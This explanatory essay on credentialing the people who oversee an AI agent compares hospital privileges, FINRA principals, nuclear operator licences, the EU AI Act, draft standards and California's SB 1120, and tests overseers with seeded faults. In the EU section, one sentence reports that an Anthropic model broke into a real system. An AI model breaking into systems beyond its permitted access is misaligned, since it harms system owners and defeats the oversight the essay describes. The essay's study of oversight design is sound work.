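American hospitals already run a similar system for fully qualified doctors. In addition to a medical licence, a doctor needs a privilege, which is a hospital's permission to provide particular treatments there. The rules below come from the Joint Commission, a private organisation that accredits hospitals.

Every new privilege starts with a period of focused review, during which the hospital monitors how the doctor uses it. The Joint Commission's *Focused Professional Practice Evaluation (FPPE)* allows no exemption for specialist certification, experience or reputation. Even a surgeon with 20 years' experience goes through it when adding a new operation. The hospital has to decide in advance how it will monitor the work, for how long, and when it needs an outside reviewer. It can also start a focused review if doubts arise about a doctor who already has the privilege.

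The hospital then reviews each doctor on an ongoing basis. Under the Joint Commission's *Ongoing Professional Practice Evaluation (OPPE)*, it examines data on the doctor at least once every 12 months and decides whether to continue, limit or revoke each privilege. Someone with qualifications essentially equal to the doctor's should judge any data on the quality of treatment. A doctor who rarely works at the hospital may add data from another hospital, but these can't replace the hospital's own monitoring. Similarly, the shop could use an engineer's record at a previous employer to supplement its own monitoring.

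The Joint Commission's *Accreditation 360* (2025) keeps both kinds of review in the rules for 2026. It also requires hospitals to offer doctors a fair hearing and an appeal if they lose privileges, and to handle health problems separately from discipline. Separating health from discipline would suit overseers too. If Mara has slept badly for a week, she should be able to hand over her reviews without a mark on her record, because otherwise she has a reason to hide her tiredness.

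### Securities principals and reactor operators

Doctors' privileges cover what they do themselves, but some financial licences cover what a person may approve. American brokerage firms employ principals, supervisors who have registered with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) and usually passed an exam for their type of business. Under FINRA's rules in 2025, a suitably qualified principal had to approve most advertisements to ordinary investors before the firm used them. Advertisements for options, contracts that give the right to buy or sell something later at a fixed price, needed approval from a registered options principal, not just a general principal. The firm also had to record who approved an advertisement and when.

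Principals had to complete continuing education every year, or their registration became inactive. If they left the industry for more than two years, they normally had to pass the exam again, although a voluntary education programme could extend the limit to five years. FINRA could also suspend or bar them for misconduct. A firm could let a salesperson with at least 18 months' recent experience act as a principal for up to 120 days before passing the exam.

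Nuclear reactors have stricter rules. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses operators, who work the controls, and senior operators, who direct them. As of 2025, a licence covered only a named plant and lasted six years. Candidates sat a written exam and handled simulated equipment failures, which resemble seeded faults. Once licensed, they took an operating test every year and another written exam at least every two years.

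To remain active, operators also had to work at least seven eight-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. Anyone who fell short had to spend at least 40 hours on shift under another licensed person's direction before returning to normal duty. In an emergency, a plant could depart from the conditions of its licence if nothing else would protect the public, but at least a senior operator had to approve the departure first. The shop's emergency rule would likewise relax the procedure but still limit who may approve.

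### Whether such regimes improve results

There is little direct evidence that these regimes improve results. *Peer evaluation and feedback for invasive medical procedures*, a systematic review, suggests that hospitals could use existing forms for assessing colleagues' endoscopies as a standard test of competence. But nobody had tried this, and researchers still had to determine what score a competent doctor should reach.

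Gray and colleagues found lower death rates among patients of doctors with high exam scores, but this doesn't show that withholding permission from doctors with low scores would save lives. Across occupations, the White House report *Occupational Licensing: A Framework for Policymakers* (2015) found that stricter licensing went with better quality in only two of 12 studies. Those studies mostly compared stricter rules with looser ones, so they provide little evidence about having no rules.

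The nuclear case is also hard to interpret because, after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American plants changed control rooms, procedures and inspections as well as improving operators' training. Any later gain in safety could come from all of these together. The shop can therefore still get its best argument for credentials from its own data, by comparing how many seeded faults get past overseers before and after it introduces credentials.

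### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act imposes a duty that resembles credentialing but is much less specific. *Article 26*, on the European Commission's website, requires organisations that use a high-risk AI system to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and to give them the necessary support. The Act doesn't define how much competence is necessary or require a test. High-risk uses include ranking job applicants and assessing whether people can repay a loan. The agent that maintains the shop's software probably doesn't count as high-risk, but a tool that ranked applicants for the shop's jobs would.

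Organisations must also keep the logs they control for at least six months. That could be too short, because some faults take longer to find. For instance, Anthropic discovered in August 2026 or later that one of its models had broken into a real system in January.

The Act is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. The European Commission's *Article 14* prohibits anyone from acting on such an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. This rule doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, so some of the uses with the gravest consequences may be exempt. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires these systems to log who confirmed each identification. It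 doesn't require this of other high-risk systems, so their logs could meet the Act's minimum without identifying the overseer.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for those in products already covered by EU safety law. A system already in use by the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but public authorities must bring even these systems into compliance by 2 August 2030.

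The regulation also weakened a broader duty that applies to every organisation using AI, including the shop if it operates in the EU. Organisations previously had to take measures to ensure their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They now have to take measures to support its development, but needn't guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) concludes that organisations should document their training but don't have to certify anyone. The regulation didn't change the duty to assign competent overseers to high-risk systems.

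Records may still protect an organisation that has no duty to certify. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, warns in *AI literacy* that a lack of literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, especially if it leads to harm, and recommends keeping good training records. But a certificate of attendance proves only that Mara took a course, and the doctors in the trial who had taken a 20-hour AI course still made mistakes when the AI did.

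Many organisations seem unready to prove even basic human oversight. In Sharma's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a consultant who has assessed about a dozen organisations reports that they often point to an organisation chart as proof. Sharma wants them to name the reviewer, what the reviewer may decide, what triggers intervention and where to escalate problems, and to record what happens when the system behaves abnormally. This would clearly improve on a chart, but it would not show that the reviewer has the competence the Act requires.

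### What the draft standards add

European standards bodies are writing technical standards to fill in such details. Once the EU has formally cited a standard, authorities will presume that providers (the companies that develop or sell AI systems) who follow it comply with the parts of the Act it covers. DIN, the German standards institute, says its draft on human oversight, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), came out in August and was open for public comment until 7 October.

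The draft's list of contents includes competency requirements under only one heading, for people who review remote biometric identifications. For oversight in general, it lists training material, testing for automation bias, overload, and the review of oversight assignments. The standard may still address competence through the provider's instructions. In February, VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) described a planned standard under which those instructions would state what competence a customer's overseers need. That would help, because the provider knows how the AI tends to fail. But the provider of the shop's agent wouldn't know how the payment service handles receipts, so the shop would have to add its own requirements.

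A separate draft on logging, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from logs how a system was functioning. This is meant to let an authority or the provider verify that the system kept to its approved version and intended use. An auditor could verify this without learning anything about the overseer. The draft does improve on the six-month minimum for keeping logs, because it would require logs about irreversible harm to be kept until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause.

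CEN, the European standards committee, expects to publish the logging standard at the end of May 2027, about six months before the first duties apply. Until then, organisations can use non-binding advice such as the *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI regulator. ISO/IEC's international *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) is also still a draft.

### California's rule on denying care

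California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, ties competence to the particular decision more closely than the EU's rules do. When health insurers use AI to assess whether a treatment is medically necessary, the AI may not deny, delay or modify care on those grounds. Only a physician or other health professional who is licensed and "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues" may do so, after considering the patient's history and the treating doctor's recommendation. A licence alone is not enough, since an eye specialist, for example, might not be competent to decide whether to refuse chemotherapy.

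The restriction covers refusals because a wrong refusal can leave a patient without treatment, while a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money. At the shop, a wrong approval is usually more dangerous, so Mara needs a credential to approve a change to payment code, while any engineer can pause the agent. Anyone who adopts credentials should first work out whether a wrong approval or a wrong refusal does more harm.

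SB 1120 doesn't set a test of competence, so an insurer could judge competence by a doctor's specialty. The law also can't ensure that the doctor gives each case enough time. California already required insurers to give the treating doctor the name and telephone number of the professional responsible for a denial. This lets someone outside the insurer question the decision, which an internal log does not.

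### When credentials become paperwork

Hospitals provide good evidence that credentials can become a formality. Vargas reports in *Joint Commission Update 2026* that inspectors found a problem with the rules for medical staff in 973 of 2,076 hospital inspections in 2025, or nearly half. Three of the four most common problems concerned ongoing review.

Many hospitals assessed all doctors on the same data, such as how promptly they completed records or how long their patients stayed. These figures show very little about whether an anaesthetist gives anaesthetics safely. Other hospitals relied on a department chief's opinion or a checklist, or had no data at all when a doctor's privileges came up for renewal. Some staff performed procedures they had no privileges for. These failures are in the most important parts of the system, but inspectors report what they find wrong, so their findings don't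 show how well it works elsewhere.

Completed records are easier to count than good judgement. *Optimizing Professional Practice Evaluation to Enable a Nonpunitive Learning Health System Approach* describes a hospital programme that tracks prompt record-keeping and annual training for all its doctors. The programme also lets the head of each clinical area choose measures specific to the specialty, and these probably provide most of the useful information.

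Vargas suggests that hospitals randomly check whether doctors hold privileges for the procedures they performed. The shop's harness can go further by checking the approver's credentials before every action and blocking the action if they don't match. But this check is useful only if the credentials reflect competence, so the shop should issue them only on the basis of how people perform on decisions with known answers. It should require them only for classes of action where a mistake would be serious and hard to spot.

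The test need not be expensive. With the invented figures from the assignment rule, a specialist's review of 29 seeded faults would cost $1,740, at $60 each. If the test lets the shop give risky payment changes to a real specialist instead of a generalist, saving $99 per request, the shop will recover that cost after 18 requests. Designing good faults would cost more, but the shop can reuse them to test several engineers.

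### Whether the overseer takes the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) uses the term for an operator who absorbs the blame and so protects the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver. One of Elish's cases is Three Mile Island, where licensed operators took much of the blame although a misleading indicator light had helped to convince them that an open valve was closed. A credential could make this shifting of blame worse at the shop, because managers could point out that Mara was qualified and had approved the change.

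Fear of blame can also change how people work. *Focused Professional Practice Evaluation and the Weaponization of Anonymous Reporting* surveyed doctors about focused review and anonymous complaints. About 71 per cent reported delays or defensive medicine (care that protects the doctor more than it helps the patient), and 57 per cent avoided complex cases. Only five of about 120 saw any benefit. Doctors with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer, so these figures can't show how common the problem is. But an overseer with similar worries might refuse every difficult proposal, and the shop would notice only if it tracked false refusals.

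A good record can also protect the overseer. In the case of the missing receipts, it showed that the request contained no test of receipts and that the issuer had accepted a narrow set of faults as evidence. Mara could use it to show that she was over her daily limit or had only two minutes to decide. This protection depends on who reads the record and why. The shop should therefore commit in advance to investigating the request, the workload and the credential before it considers disciplining an overseer who acted in good faith, and should give Mara access to her own records.

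In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies and argues that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies expect of them, and that the policies then do harm by making flawed algorithms look acceptable. Green would require a government agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

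Credentials based on tests go some way towards meeting this demand, because they produce evidence about the people who will do the overseeing. If nobody passes, Green would want the shop to stop the agent from changing payment code. Green's criticism applies in full if the shop instead lowers the pass mark until somebody qualifies. The shop should therefore set the minimum catch rate before anyone takes the test, and base it on the harm a missed fault could do. Credentials don't help with Green's other concern, whether the organisation should be using the AI at all, and the shop's customers have no vote on that however well Mara does on the test.

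### Whether credentials shut out capable people

Licences can also exclude people who would do the job well, especially if they require a degree or years of experience. The shop has little reason to require either, since neither reliably identifies a good overseer. An accountant who notices every wrong refund should be able to earn a credential for changes to refund rules, with an engineer checking the code. Similarly, the Joint Commission does not exempt famous doctors from focused review, so they have to show what they can do like everyone else.

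A test can still unfairly favour people who read quickly in the company's working language or who know how whoever designed the faults thinks. The shop can reduce this by having several people write the faults, reviewing results for different groups and letting candidates challenge questions. Appeals should go to someone other than the issuer.

The risk is greater in a small business. If Mara is the only person who may approve payment code, every correction to it stops when she goes on holiday, and the managers will be tempted to make an exception. A rule like FINRA's 120-day rule could prevent the delay, but it lets a person approve before passing the exam, which would be risky for payment code. The shop could instead share a specialist with another company, though the specialist would first have to learn how the shop's payment service works. A generalist who has already been judging payment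 requests for practice might also qualify before Mara's holiday.
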